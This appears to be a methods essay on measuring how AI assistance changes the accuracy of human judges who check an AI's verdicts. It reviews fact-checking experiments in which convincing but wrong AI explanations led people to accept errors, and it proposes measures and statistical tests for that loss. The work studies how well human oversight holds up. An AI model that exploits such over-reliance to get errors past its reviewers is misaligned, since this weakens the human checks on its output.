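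However, asking for a first answer may change how people use the advice. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research which found that making people decide before they see an AI's advice can reduce over-reliance. So an experiment that asks for one could find a smaller L than the same assistant would cause in a workplace where judges see its verdict immediately. Judges may also become attached to their first answers and reject good advice. Xu and colleagues saw signs of this even without asking for first answers, when participants who had apparently formed a strong opinion from reading a long text overrode a correct suggestion. Researchers could measure the effect by asking only a random half of the assisted judges for a first answer.

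### How often the assistant should be wrong

The most realistic choice is to give judges a random sample of the assistant's work, because the errors are then real and as common as they would be in practice. But if the assistant is right 95% of the time, 400 items will include only about 20 errors, which is very few for estimating L.

Researchers can include more errors and still use only real ones. The first study in *Confirmation bias* gave each participant three questions that the model had already answered correctly and one that it had got wrong. Participants still had good reason to trust the model, but each of them saw a question where that trust could mislead them.

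Another way to find more errors is to select items on which the model has low confidence, as Jain and colleagues and Xu and colleagues did. This suits a system that sends only those items to people, but it leaves out the model's confident errors. In Xu and colleagues' full test set, the unassisted majority was right and GPT-5-mini wrong on 85 questions, but selecting by confidence sent only nine of these to people. In the tests of spotting deception, the model's confidence was almost useless for telling its right answers from its wrong ones. A value of L from low-confidence items may therefore not apply to confident errors.

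Assigning sides, as in consultancy, makes half the advice wrong. *Confirmation bias* notes that this gives an experiment equal power to detect differences on right and wrong advice. But judges who always defer then score no better than chance, whereas they would score above chance if the assistant were usually right. An experiment with assigned sides therefore can't show how judges behave when deferring is normally a good strategy.

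Raising the error rate also changes the pooled result. The pooling formula gives only a rough estimate of the result at the natural rate, because people who often see the assistant make mistakes may become more suspicious of it.

### What judges know about the assistant

Judges' decisions depend partly on how reliable they think the assistant is, so a paper should report what the researchers told them about it. Jain and colleagues warned raters in several places that the evidence could be misleading and that the predicted rating could be wrong, but raters still over-relied on the aid's full output.

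Telling judges the assistant's measured accuracy is more informative. Guo and colleagues point out that people may follow an AI too much or too little because they don't know how often it is right. If judges know that figure and still lose accuracy on the assistant-wrong items, a more likely explanation is that they can't tell which advice is bad.

Any accuracy figure given to judges has to be true of the items in the experiment. Telling them that an assistant is 95% accurate would mislead them if the researchers had selected items on which it is right only 75% of the time. Giving the exact share can also reveal too much. A participant who knows that one of four answers is wrong can look for the odd one out, which nobody could do in ordinary work. *Confirmation bias* told participants only that the model was usually right, which was true but left them to estimate for themselves how often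 it failed.

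## Which figures to compute, test and report

Once researchers have sorted the items and collected answers in both conditions, the essential results fit in one small table. Any paper reporting judge accuracy with an AI assistant could include it.

| | Items | Ratings (without / with assistant) | Accuracy without assistant (95% interval) | Accuracy with assistant (95% interval) | Difference (95% interval) |
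|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant right | | | | | G = |
| Assistant wrong | | | | | L = |
| All items | | | | | Pooled change = |
| Always-defer benchmark | | – | – | | Assisted judges minus benchmark = |
| Assistant's accuracy in ordinary use | | – | – | | – |

The *always-defer benchmark* is the score of a judge who always adopts the assistant's verdict, so it equals the assistant's accuracy on the experiment's items. The last row matters when researchers picked items on which the assistant was wrong unusually often. Readers can use both figures to work out how the pooled result would change with a more realistic mix of items.

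The unassisted accuracies show how much room there was for a gain or a loss. Xu and colleagues' unassisted participants scored 19.3% on the assistant-wrong questions, so L could not have exceeded 19.3 points. Assisted accuracy on the same questions matters most to anyone who wants to use the judges as a safeguard. It was 24.6%, so judges still got about three-quarters of these questions wrong, even though L was negative. G and L show how much the assistance changed accuracy, which neither column of accuracies shows alone.

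Comparing assisted judges with the always-defer benchmark shows whether the judges improved on the assistant's own verdicts. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, the advice was right 75% of the time, but participants with the fullest display scored 66.9%. Across all four displays, participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of decisions. They corrected an error in 9.7% of all decisions and introduced one in 20.8%, which left them about 11 points below the benchmark. Xu and colleagues' assisted participants scored 38.3%, about the same as the 37.7% they would have scored by copying the model's most common answers.

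The table has separate columns for items and ratings because 1,000 ratings could come from 1,000 items rated once each or ten items rated 100 times each. Readers can learn little about the assistant's other mistakes from ten items, however many people rate them.

### Measures that use the judge's first answer

If judges answer once before seeing the assistance, researchers can also compute two measures that *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed.

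*Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) measures how often judges let the assistant correct them:

RAIR = cases where the judge switched to the assistant's right answer / all cases where the judge's first answer was wrong and the assistant was right

*Relative self-reliance* (RSR) measures how often judges held on to a right answer against wrong advice:

RSR = cases where the judge kept a right first answer / all cases where the judge's first answer was right and the assistant was wrong

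Both measures equal 1 for a judge who always sides with whoever is right. Like Guo and colleagues' definition of reliance, they leave out every case in which the judge and assistant agreed from the start. They also leave out some disagreements when there are more than two options. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), for example, participants had to diagnose a cold, influenza or dengue fever. If a participant first says cold and the AI says influenza, but the patient has dengue, neither measure counts the case.

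With two options, and judges who never abandon an answer that the assistant shares, the measures have a simple relation to G and L:

- G = RAIR × (1 − unassisted accuracy on assistant-right items)
- L = (1 − RSR) × unassisted accuracy on assistant-wrong items

The judges in the earlier worked example scored 70% alone, 90% with right advice and 40% with wrong advice. They corrected 20 of every 30 mistakes on the assistant-right items, so RAIR is 0.67. They kept 40 of every 70 right answers on the assistant-wrong items, so RSR is 0.57. If the assistant-wrong items had been harder, and the judges alone had got only 20% of them right, the same RSR would give an L of about nine points instead of 30. The judges would be just as easy to mislead, but they would have fewer right answers to lose. A small L on hard items may therefore be a poor guide to how judges would handle easier ones, and RSR helps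 to show this.

The drawback is that RSR uses only a fraction of the data. If judges' first answers are right on 20% of the items where the assistant is wrong, 100 ratings of those items provide only 20 usable cases.

Papers should report RAIR and RSR separately, because one can rise while the other falls, and an average of the two could hide the fall. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), RAIR was 0.3% to 32.9% higher with explanations that included examples than with explanations based only on features of the case (99% confidence interval). But RSR was 1.0% to 24.6% lower with examples than with no explanation (95% confidence interval). Both intervals almost reach zero, so the effects could be small.

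### Telling right advice from wrong

Researchers without first answers can measure how much more often judges follow right advice than wrong advice:

discrimination = rate of following right advice − rate of following wrong advice

Discrimination is the rate at which a judge follows right advice minus the rate at which they follow wrong advice. It is 1 for a judge who follows all the right advice and none of the wrong advice, and 0 for a judge who follows both equally often, including one who always defers. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, it was 0.116 with the plainest display (67.8% minus 56.2%) and 0.128 with the fullest (77.4% minus 64.6%). Discrimination barely changed, although overall accuracy rose by 5.1 points.

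Discrimination also needs an unassisted comparison, because judges can "follow" advice by coincidence. With two options, judges who ignore the assistant and score 70% on every kind of item will match 70% of its right verdicts and 30% of its wrong ones, which is a discrimination of 0.4. The assisted judges in the worked example followed 90% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice, which is a discrimination of only 0.3. The assistance made them worse at separating right verdicts from wrong ones, even in the version where pooled accuracy rose by ten points.

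A closely related figure is *equal-weight accuracy*, the plain average of accuracy on the assistant-right and assistant-wrong items:

equal-weight accuracy = (accuracy when the assistant is right + accuracy when it is wrong) / 2

A judge who always defers has an equal-weight accuracy of 50%, however accurate the assistant is. In the worked example, equal-weight accuracy falls from 70% to 65% in all three versions, while the change in pooled accuracy ranges from +10 to −5 percentage points. In the used-car experiment, equal-weight accuracy was 55.8% with the plainest display and 56.4% with the fullest. With two options, equal-weight accuracy is half of one plus discrimination, so a paper needs only one of them. With more options, one no longer determines the other, because a judge can reject a wrong suggestion and still choose another wrong answer.

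Equal-weight accuracy is what pooled accuracy would be if the assistant were right half the time. In a consultancy experiment with evenly assigned sides, the pooled figure is therefore already the equal-weight accuracy. Equal-weight accuracy can still hide a loss, because a 20-point gain with one kind of assistance and a 20-point loss with the other cancel out. It is a useful addition to the four accuracies but can't replace them.

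### Three meanings of "over-reliance"

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on human decisions with AI advice. Thirteen reported a figure for over-reliance, ten reported RAIR and nine reported RSR. The reviewers conclude that the field hasn't settled on its measures. The word "over-reliance" has at least three meanings in papers on oversight and AI advice.

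Over-reliance most commonly means accepting wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis point out that this definition includes people who had already chosen a wrong answer and kept it after the AI agreed.

Jain and colleagues use another meaning of over-reliance, which amounts to a positive L. Von Felten and colleagues apply a similar idea to single decisions, counting over-reliance only when someone changes a right first answer to follow wrong advice.

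Some researchers, including Xu and colleagues, also count it as a sign of over-reliance if judges gain less from the assistant when it is wrong than when it is right. This is weak evidence of a problem, because any assistant whose content influences judges will tend to help them more when that content is correct.

The three meanings can lead to different conclusions about the same judges. In the first two rows below, each item has two options.

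| Judges | Accepted wrong advice | L | Change when right / when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the assistant, score 70% throughout | 30% | 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Worked example | 60% | 30 points | +20 / −30 |
| Xu and colleagues' participants | 61.0% | −5.3 points | +17.4 / +5.3 |

The last two groups accepted wrong advice about equally often, yet assistance lowered one group's accuracy on the assistant-wrong items by 30 points and may have slightly raised the other's. The judges who ignored the assistant would also have an "over-reliance rate" of 30%. L is the right figure for claims about whether assistance did harm. The rate of accepting wrong advice is better for measuring how many of the assistant's errors get past the judges, whether or not the assistant caused the judges' mistakes.

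*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) describes over-reliance differently again, as people failing to rely on themselves when they outperform the AI. This focuses on whether the person had good reason to reject the advice rather than whether the advice was wrong.

### Whether the judge could have known

Guo and colleagues base their criticism of the usual measures on this distinction. Suppose an assistant has a 90% chance of being right about a certain kind of item, and a judge who is unsure follows it. If the advice turns out to be wrong, most measures count this as a failure, although following it was the best decision given the available information. The usual measures also give every mistake the same weight. Yet choosing the assistant hardly lowers accuracy on average when it is about as likely to be right as the judge, and lowers it a lot when the assistant is far less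 reliable.

Their alternative is to compare real judges with an imaginary rational one, who sees the item, the judge's first answer and the assistant's verdict, and then picks whichever answer is more likely to be right. They define four scores:

- The baseline is the better of always using the judge's first answer and always using the assistant's.
- The benchmark is the rational judge's score.
- The constrained benchmark is the rational judge's score when it has to follow the assistant exactly as often as the real judge did.
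- The last score is the one the real judge achieved.

The *reliance loss* is the gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark, and it comes from the judge following the assistant too often or too rarely. The *discrimination loss* is the gap between the constrained benchmark and the real score, and it comes from the judge following the assistant on the wrong items. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the baseline and the benchmark, which is the most that combining judge and assistant could add.

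Suppose the judge and assistant disagree on 100 items with two options each. Fifty of the items share a visible feature, and the assistant is right on 90% of those and 30% of the rest. Always following the assistant gives 60 right answers and always keeping the judge's first answer gives 40, so the baseline is the higher of these, 60. A rational judge follows the assistant on the 50 items with the feature and keeps the first answer on the rest, which gives 45 + 35 = 80.

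Now suppose a real judge follows the assistant 70 times, on 40 of the items where it is reliable and 30 where it isn't. On average this judge gets 60 answers right, no better than copying the assistant. A rational judge would get 72 if forced to follow 70 times, and 80 if free to choose how often to follow. The real judge therefore falls 20 short, losing 8 by following too often (a reliance loss of 0.4) and 12 by following on the wrong items (a discrimination loss of 0.6). Telling this judge to trust the assistant less would recover at most 8 of the 20.

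Guo and colleagues applied the method to an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had led people to over-rely on the AI. The reanalysis found that people followed the AI more often than the rational judge would, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so helping people recognise those questions would probably do more good than a general warning.

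Another reanalysis covered an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than people at this task that even the rational judge gained little from their answers, so participants had almost no chance of beating the always-defer benchmark. Researchers can run the same check on pilot data before concluding from a full experiment that judges add nothing.

The method requires first answers, an assumption that the final decision is either the judge's answer or the assistant's, and an estimate of how likely each was to be right on each kind of item. If every item is a different long text, the calculation can treat the rational judge as knowing the correct answer to each one simply because that answer is in the data. Guo and colleagues use this inflated score as an upper bound and group similar items to get a lower one.

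For most oversight experiments, G and L are therefore a more practical minimum. They measure how accuracy changed, and researchers can compute them without deciding whether anyone made an unreasonable choice. A developer still needs to know how many errors got through, even if the judges had no way to spot them. The decomposition is useful when researchers want to know why the errors got through and what might prevent them.

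### Testing the difference

Most experiments collect several ratings from each judge and several for each item, so the ratings aren't independent. A mixed-effects logistic regression can allow for both kinds of repetition. It models the log-odds of a correct answer, which is the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

log-odds(correct) = b0 + b1 × assisted + b2 × right + b3 × (assisted × right) + judge effect + item effect

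"Assisted" is 1 for ratings made with the assistant and 0 otherwise. "Right" is 1 for assistant-right items and 0 for assistant-wrong items. The effect of assistance on assistant-wrong items is therefore b1, and a negative b1 corresponds to a positive L. The effect on assistant-right items is b1 + b3, which corresponds to G. The interaction, b3, is the difference between the two effects.

The last two terms are random effects, which let some judges be better than others and some items be harder. Mishra and colleagues fitted a model with random effects for participants and listings, and found that accuracy varied a great deal between listings but hardly at all between participants. They estimated that participants with the plainest display would be right about 64% of the time on a typical listing, 42% on a listing one standard deviation harder, and 82% on a listing one standard deviation easier.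 Where there are enough data, the model should also let the effect of assistance vary between items and judges. If it doesn't, its intervals for G and L may be too narrow.

A given change in log-odds corresponds to more percentage points near 50% accuracy than near 95%, so papers should also report G and L in percentage points. Bootstrapping can give confidence intervals for both by recomputing them on many random resamples of the data. Each resample should draw whole items and whole judges, because drawing single ratings would ignore that the same judges and items appear repeatedly.

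The interaction matters because researchers often test the two groups of items separately, find a significant effect in only one, and conclude that the effects differ. The used-car experiment shows why that conclusion isn't justified. Written explanations significantly increased how often participants followed right advice, from 69.9% to 74.6% (p-value 0.007). Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, which was not a significant change (p-value 0.515). But when Mishra and colleagues tested whether the effect on following differed between right and wrong advice, the p-value was about 0.4. They conclude that the result isn't evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

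The outcome in that test was whether the judge followed the advice, whereas in the model above it is whether the judge answered correctly. With two options, this changes what the interaction measures. If the outcome is correctness, the interaction measures whether assistance affected accuracy differently on the two groups of items (G + L, in points). If the outcome is following, it measures whether discrimination changed (G − L).

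In the same experiment, the separate photograph and specification verdicts raised accuracy by 0.250 on the log-odds scale where the advice was right and lowered it by 0.290 where it was wrong. Combining the published estimates gives a difference of 0.54 between these effects, with a standard error of about 0.165, which is clearly significant. When the outcome was whether participants followed the advice, the interaction was −0.019, with a p-value of 0.908, so there was no sign that the separate verdicts changed participants' ability to choose between right and wrong advice. A paper should state whether the interaction it tested had accuracy or following as its outcome.

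A non-significant loss also doesn't show that assistance is safe. For the written explanations, the 95% interval for the odds of overriding wrong advice ran from 31% lower to 20% higher. The lower end is a fall of roughly seven or eight points from an override rate of 40%. Mishra and colleagues calculated that they had an 80% chance of detecting an overall effect of 3.7 points, and they treat smaller effects as unresolved rather than absent. Researchers should decide before the experiment how large a loss they would accept, say five points, and claim that assistance is safe only if the whole interval for L lies below that limit.

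### How many ratings the assistant-wrong items need

Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 ratings in each condition with an assistant that is right 90% of the time. If judges are about 50% accurate in both conditions, the 95% margin on the pooled change is about ±4 points. The estimate of L, however, uses only the 100 ratings in each condition that concern assistant-wrong items. Treating the ratings as independent, its margin is

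1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.139, or about ±14 points

An observed loss of ten points would therefore not be significant. An observed L of zero would be compatible with assistance lowering judges' accuracy by 14 points when the assistant was wrong. The problem gets worse as assistants improve.

| Assistant's accuracy | Assistant-wrong ratings per 1,000 | Margin on L | Ratings per condition for a margin of ±5 points |
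|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 250 | ±9 points | about 3,100 |
| 90% | 100 | ±14 points | about 7,700 |
| 95% | 50 | ±20 points | about 15,400 |

Treating repeated ratings of the same items as independent can greatly understate the uncertainty. In the used-car experiment, participants overrode wrong advice 46.5% of the time when the photograph and specification verdicts disagreed, and 31.2% of the time when they agreed. A test that treated the 960 decisions in this comparison as independent would give a p-value of about one in a million, but the decisions covered only sixteen listings, eight of each kind. When Mishra and colleagues compared listings instead of decisions, the p-value was 0.086.

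The problem is less severe for L if both conditions use the same items, because differences in difficulty then largely cancel out. But differences in how misleading the advice is don't cancel out. If wrong advice fools almost everybody on some items and nobody on others, the average over 20 items could be far from the average over all the assistant's mistakes. More ratings of the same 20 items won't fix that, so a researcher who can collect more ratings should usually spread them over more mistakes.

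### Oversampling the assistant's errors

The most efficient way to shrink the margin on L is to include more assistant-wrong items than occur naturally. If half of the 1,000 ratings in each condition concern such items, the margin on L falls from about ±14 to ±6 points, while the margin on G rises only from about ±5 to ±6.

The raw pooled figure then describes an assistant that is right half the time. To estimate the pooled change in ordinary use, researchers can put G and L into the pooling formula with the assistant's ordinary accuracy. In the worked example, the five-point fall at 50% accuracy becomes a rise of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 30, or 15 points, at 90%. The paper should give both results and label each.

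Reweighting works only if the researchers drew items at random both from those the assistant got right and from those it got wrong. Selecting items by low confidence breaks this condition. Frequent errors can also make judges suspicious, and they may then reject more advice, good as well as bad. Both G and L would then be smaller than in ordinary use, and an experiment meant to measure the loss more precisely would underestimate it.

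Withholding the correct answers until the end should reduce this effect, since judges would then know only about the assistant's errors that they spot themselves. Mishra and colleagues gave their participants no feedback during the task. Withholding answers makes the experiment less realistic if judges in the real job would eventually find out when they had been wrong.

If different judges do the assisted and unassisted ratings, researchers can give the unassisted judges extra items that the assistant gets wrong, because those judges never see the assistant and so can't lose trust in it. If 500 of the 1,000 unassisted ratings are of such items while the assisted judges keep the natural 100, the margin on L falls from about ±14 to ±11 points. To check trust directly, researchers can randomly assign some assisted judges to the natural mix and others to the enriched one, then compare the two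 groups on the items they share. If the enriched group rejects noticeably more advice, both right and wrong, its L probably understates the L in ordinary use.

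## Fact-checking and labelling with an AI assistant

Fact-checking is a convenient task for testing AI assistance because researchers can usually find out whether a sentence is true. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared explanations by ChatGPT with passages from Wikipedia. Jain and colleagues tested nine ways of displaying the output of one fact-checking aid. Xu and colleagues showed people two candidate answers to each question. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* tested an assistant that checks court filings. All four studies separate the items the assistant got right from those it got wrong, but they differ in how much they report about each group.

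| Experiment | Accuracy in both groups | Unassisted baseline in both | Test of whether the two effects differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Published figures give z of at least 3 |
| Jain and colleagues | Yes, partly in a chart only | Yes | Fitted a suitable model, but published only the effect within each group |
| Xu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Tested each group separately; published intervals give z of about 1.7 |
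| *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* | As counts in charts | As counts in charts | No |

Here z is the difference between the two effects divided by its standard error. A value of about 2 is the usual threshold for statistical significance.

### Explanations and source passages

Si and colleagues had 80 crowdworkers, 16 in each of five conditions, each judge 20 claims as true or false. The claims came from a collection whose writers had tried to fool readers, so they were hard to judge by intuition. One group saw only the claims. Another also saw ten paragraphs that a search tool had found in Wikipedia. A third saw the claims with a short explanation that ChatGPT had written from the same paragraphs. Each explanation included ChatGPT's verdict, which was right for 78.0% of the claims.

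| | Claim only | Wikipedia passages | ChatGPT's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT right | 61% | 79% | 87% |
| ChatGPT wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% |
| All claims | 59% | 73% | 74% |

The explanations led to about the same accuracy as the passages, and people needed only 1.01 minutes per claim instead of 2.53, so someone who saw only the bottom row would choose the explanations. But the explanations had a G of 26 points and an L of 14, while the passages had a G of 18 and an L of −5. When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than chance.

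Compared with the passages, the explanations raised accuracy by 8 points where ChatGPT was right and lowered it by 19 where it was wrong, so the two would lead to equal overall accuracy if the assistant were right about 70% of the time. ChatGPT was only a little better than that, at 78%, and neither group matched the score they would have got by copying its verdicts. When the researchers had ChatGPT judge the claims without the Wikipedia passages, it was right on 59.5% of them. If people had trusted its explanations from that test as much as the original ones, they would probably have done better with the passages.

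Participants' comments help to explain the loss. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, even when the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. Others knew nothing about the topic and decided to trust ChatGPT. Participants spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones, so the wrong explanations don't seem to have made them check more carefully.

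The size of the loss is uncertain. Si and colleagues call the drop from 49% to 35% significant, but each group had only 16 people, and their accuracies varied widely. The published means and standard deviations give a 95% interval for L of roughly −3 to 31 points. The drop passes the usual significance threshold only in a one-sided test, which the paper seems to have used, judging by its other p-values. The evidence that the explanations had different effects in the two groups of claims is much stronger. The difference between the effects, G + L, is 40 points, and z is about 3 even on the least favourable assumption about how each participant's two scores are related.

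The researchers tried two remedies. In one, participants saw ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim side by side. In the other, they saw the explanation together with the passages. Both reduced over-reliance on wrong explanations, but neither made people more accurate overall than showing them the passages alone did.

Jain and colleagues cite a later study of disinformation by Schmitt and colleagues (2024), which found a similar problem. Written explanations could make non-experts more accurate but also led them to trust the AI blindly when it was wrong.

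### Nine displays of the same fact-check

Jain and colleagues could test more precisely what causes the loss, because their aid produced its fact-checks in separate parts. The aid was a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro that they had trained on fact-checks written by people. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. They used the share of the remaining runs that agreed with this verdict as the aid's confidence.

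The researchers planned to accept the AI's label when its confidence was above 62% and to ask people about the rest. This left the 280 sentences mentioned earlier, on which the aid was right only 60.5% of the time. The groups averaged about 72 raters. Eight of the nine assisted groups saw different parts of the aid's output, and the ninth saw two complete fact-checks arguing for opposite verdicts.

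The table shows the baseline and six of the nine displays. The paper gives some of these accuracies only as regression coefficients or bars in a chart, so the entries marked "about" are estimates from the coefficients and overall accuracies. As a check, the same method gives 79.5% for the evidence display when the aid was right, compared with the published 79.3%.

| What raters saw | Aid right | Aid wrong | All 280 sentences | G (points) | L (points) |
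|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% | – | – |
| Search results | about 71% | about 64% | 68.7% | about 0 | about −3 |
| Search results and selected evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% | 8.0 | −2.5 |
| Overall verdict and confidence | about 78% | about 53% | about 68% | about 7 | about 9 |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% | about 15 | about 17 |
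| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% | about 46% | about 69% | about 13 | about 16 |
| Two opposing fact-checks | about 69% | about 58% | 64.9% | about −2 | about 3 |

Adding reasoning and verdicts to the evidence nearly doubled the gain when the aid was right, but turned a slight benefit into a large loss when it was wrong. Raters who saw all three misjudged about 55% of the sentences the aid had got wrong, compared with 38.5% for raters working alone. Their pooled accuracy was still 2.5 points above the baseline, because the aid was right 60.5% of the time and this display needed it to be right only about 53% of the time to break even.

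The displays differ more clearly in equal-weight accuracy, the plain average of the two groups. It was 66.4% without assistance, 71.7% with search results and evidence, and about 65.5% when raters also saw reasoning and verdicts. The verdicts seem to have moved raters towards the aid's answer, whether it was right or wrong, without helping them tell the difference. In the ChatGPT experiment, equal-weight accuracy was 55% for people who saw only the claim, 61% with explanations and 66.5% with passages. In both experiments, people did best on this measure when they saw source material and had to reach their own conclusion.

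The opposing fact-checks barely helped raters on either group of sentences. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored these fact-checks because they contained twice as much text as the next longest display. The researchers also hadn't trained the aid to argue for both sides, so this is a weak test of debate.

### How secure is the result for evidence?

The caption to the chart of overall accuracy gives unassisted accuracy as 69.3%, but the appendix gives 67.3%. The 69.3% is probably a slip, because weighting the unassisted accuracy on the two groups of sentences by their shares gives 0.605 × 71.3 + 0.395 × 61.5 = 67.4%. Using 69.3% would cut the overall benefit of evidence from 6.0 points to 4.0, and would make it look as if evidence with reasoning and verdicts had made almost no difference.

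Jain and colleagues conclude that search results with evidence were the only display that helped when the assistant was right and did no harm when it was wrong. The estimates fit that description, but the statistical support is modest. The p-value for the improvement was 0.023 on all 280 sentences and 0.009 on those where the assistant was right. Neither value is corrected for the comparison of nine displays with the baseline. A simple correction would require a p-value below about 0.006.

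The claim that evidence did no harm depends on the roughly 110 sentences that the aid got wrong. The standard errors for other displays suggest that the data are compatible with a loss of around six points. The true uncertainty may be larger, because the researchers' model for this analysis allowed for differences between raters but not between sentences. It is also unclear whether evidence helped more when the aid was right than when it was wrong. The estimated improvements were 8.0 and 2.5 points, a difference that chance could easily produce.

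The harm from the fullest displays is much more certain. Both p-values were below 0.001, so the harm would remain significant after correcting for nine comparisons. The effects in the two groups of sentences also have opposite signs, and the gap between them is several times its likely standard error.

The evidence is weaker for the researchers' proposal that raters over-rely when they see the overall verdict together with something else, such as reasoning or a confidence score. For the verdict with a confidence score, the loss was just significant (coefficient −0.356, p-value 0.042). The three displays missing from the table had coefficients between −0.172 and −0.343, or losses of about four to eight points, and none was significant. One of them showed the overall verdict alone. The difference between −0.356 and −0.343 is far too small to support a rule. It is safer to conclude that most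 displays containing the aid's conclusions or reasoning probably did some harm, and that those containing both did the most.

### Bonuses and practice

Jain and colleagues tested whether raters would catch more of the aid's mistakes if they had a reason to try harder. They offered to double raters' hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were right. On the sentences that the aid had got wrong, unassisted raters' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1% (p-value 0.049), but raters who saw the aid's evidence, reasoning and verdicts did not improve. Based on the published coefficient, their accuracy on those sentences was about 40%, which makes L about 27 points.

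The bonus therefore seems to have increased the loss from assistance by improving the unassisted baseline. An experiment that gave the bonus only to assisted raters, and compared them with unassisted raters who got no bonus, would not have shown this. The comparison is imperfect because the assisted groups with a bonus worked a week after the unassisted group. But it doesn't support the idea that money reduces over-reliance, which Jain and colleagues had taken from earlier research.

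Practice had a similar effect. In the last wave of experiments, when the pool of raters had more experience, unassisted raters scored 74.1% on the 280 sentences, up from 67.3%. Raters who saw everything, including the confidence score, scored 70.0%, significantly worse than unassisted raters (p = 0.004). Showing raters only the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and neither did showing them the evidence, reasoning and verdicts without the confidence score.

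Raters who saw the full display scored 70.0%, barely above the estimate of 69% for the same display in the earlier wave, while unassisted raters had improved by almost seven points. One explanation is that raters who could already do better than the aid had less to learn from it and more correct judgments to abandon.

The paper reports only pooled accuracy for this wave, so readers can't check whether the new harm came from sentences that the aid got wrong. People could take part in more than one of the wave's four experiments.

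Assistance didn't save time here either. All nine displays made raters slower than the baseline, and showing only the search results slowed them most. The most accurate display was also among the slower ones, so a developer with a fixed budget would have to weigh more accurate labels against more labels.

### Two candidate answers

Xu and colleagues gave their participants two conclusions rather than sources. This raised the participants' accuracy by 17.4 points on the 46 questions that GPT-5-mini had got right and by 5.3 points on the 76 it had got wrong, as the table of their four accuracies showed.

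Each condition produced 366 answers. Unassisted participants gave 104 correct answers (28.4%) and assisted participants gave 140 (38.3%). Of the 36 additional correct answers, 24 were to questions the model had got right and 12 to questions it had got wrong. So two-thirds of the pooled improvement came from questions the model had got right, although these made up just over a third of all questions.

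Xu and colleagues conclude that seeing the model's answers caused over-reliance. Their main reason is that the improvement was significant where the model was right (p-value 0.006) but not where it was wrong (p-value 0.213). That comparison can't show that the two effects differ, for the reason the used-car experiment illustrated. The published intervals allow a rough test:

- The gain of 17.4 points has an interval of 5.8 to 29.0, which implies a standard error of about 5.9 points.
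- The gain of 5.3 points has an interval of −2.2 to 12.7, which implies a standard error of about 3.8 points.
- The difference is 12.1 points, with a standard error of √(5.9² + 3.8²), or about 7.0. This gives z = 1.7 and a p-value of about 0.09.

The difference could therefore lie anywhere between about −2 and 26 points. The evidence is weaker still on the log-odds scale, which accounts for the very low starting accuracy on the questions the model got wrong. Assistance roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer when the model was right and raised them by a little over a third when it was wrong, and the difference between these effects has a z of about 1.2. Both tests are approximate. The published intervals are about as wide as they would be if all the answers were independent, although each participant answered several questions and each question received three answers.

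The researchers also point out that participants adopted a suggestion 77.0% of the time when the model was right and 61.0% of the time when it was wrong. When the model was wrong, participants who adopted its suggestion were right 22.0% of the time, compared with 28.9% for those who rejected it. But participants chose whether to adopt a suggestion, so those who rejected it may have known more about the question. The gap is also small enough to be chance. Even those who adopted a suggestion did no worse than unassisted participants, who scored 19.3% on the same questions.

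So the published figures neither show nor rule out that the suggestions lowered accuracy where the model was wrong, because one of the two candidates could still be correct on these questions. If 61.0% of participants adopted a suggestion and 22.0% of those were right, then about 13% of all answers to these questions were correct AI suggestions. Only about 11% were correct answers that participants reached against the AI's advice.

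That 11% is well below the unassisted 19.3%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because some unassisted participants may have given an answer that matched one of the model's candidates. But the small average improvement could hide some harm on questions where both candidates were wrong.

Xu and colleagues looked at questions where both suggested answers were wrong, among all 191 questions for which they had collected assisted answers. On 15 of these, most unassisted participants were right but most assisted participants weren't. Eight of the 15 asked people to look up facts. Others were tedious, such as working through nested logical expressions, and the researchers think participants used the suggestions as a shortcut. On another 18 questions, most assisted participants were right despite two wrong suggestions.

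These counts show that people sometimes made a mistake by following the model, but not how often its suggestions caused the mistakes. With three different people in each condition, the majority answer on some questions would change by chance. The paper also doesn't report how many of the 18 questions most unassisted participants had answered correctly. Reporting accuracy with and without assistance on every question where both candidates were wrong would show the effect of the suggestions directly, and the researchers already have the data.

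### When several people label each item

Labelling projects often collect several labels for each item and keep the most common one, which works best when people make different mistakes. In the same experiment by Xu and colleagues, taking the majority answer raised unassisted accuracy from 28.4% to 35.2%, but assisted accuracy only from 38.3% to 38.5%. The benefit of the suggestions shrank from 9.9 points for individuals to 3.3 points for majorities, and none of the differences between conditions was significant in the researchers' model of majority answers.

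The likely reason is that the suggestions led different people to the same wrong answers. On the 20 fact-lookup questions, assistance raised individual accuracy slightly, from 31.7% to 36.7%, but lowered the accuracy of the majority answer from 45% to 30%. The model's own accuracy was also 30%. With so few questions the numbers are unreliable, but they illustrate how assistance can improve individual labels a little and still make the final dataset worse.

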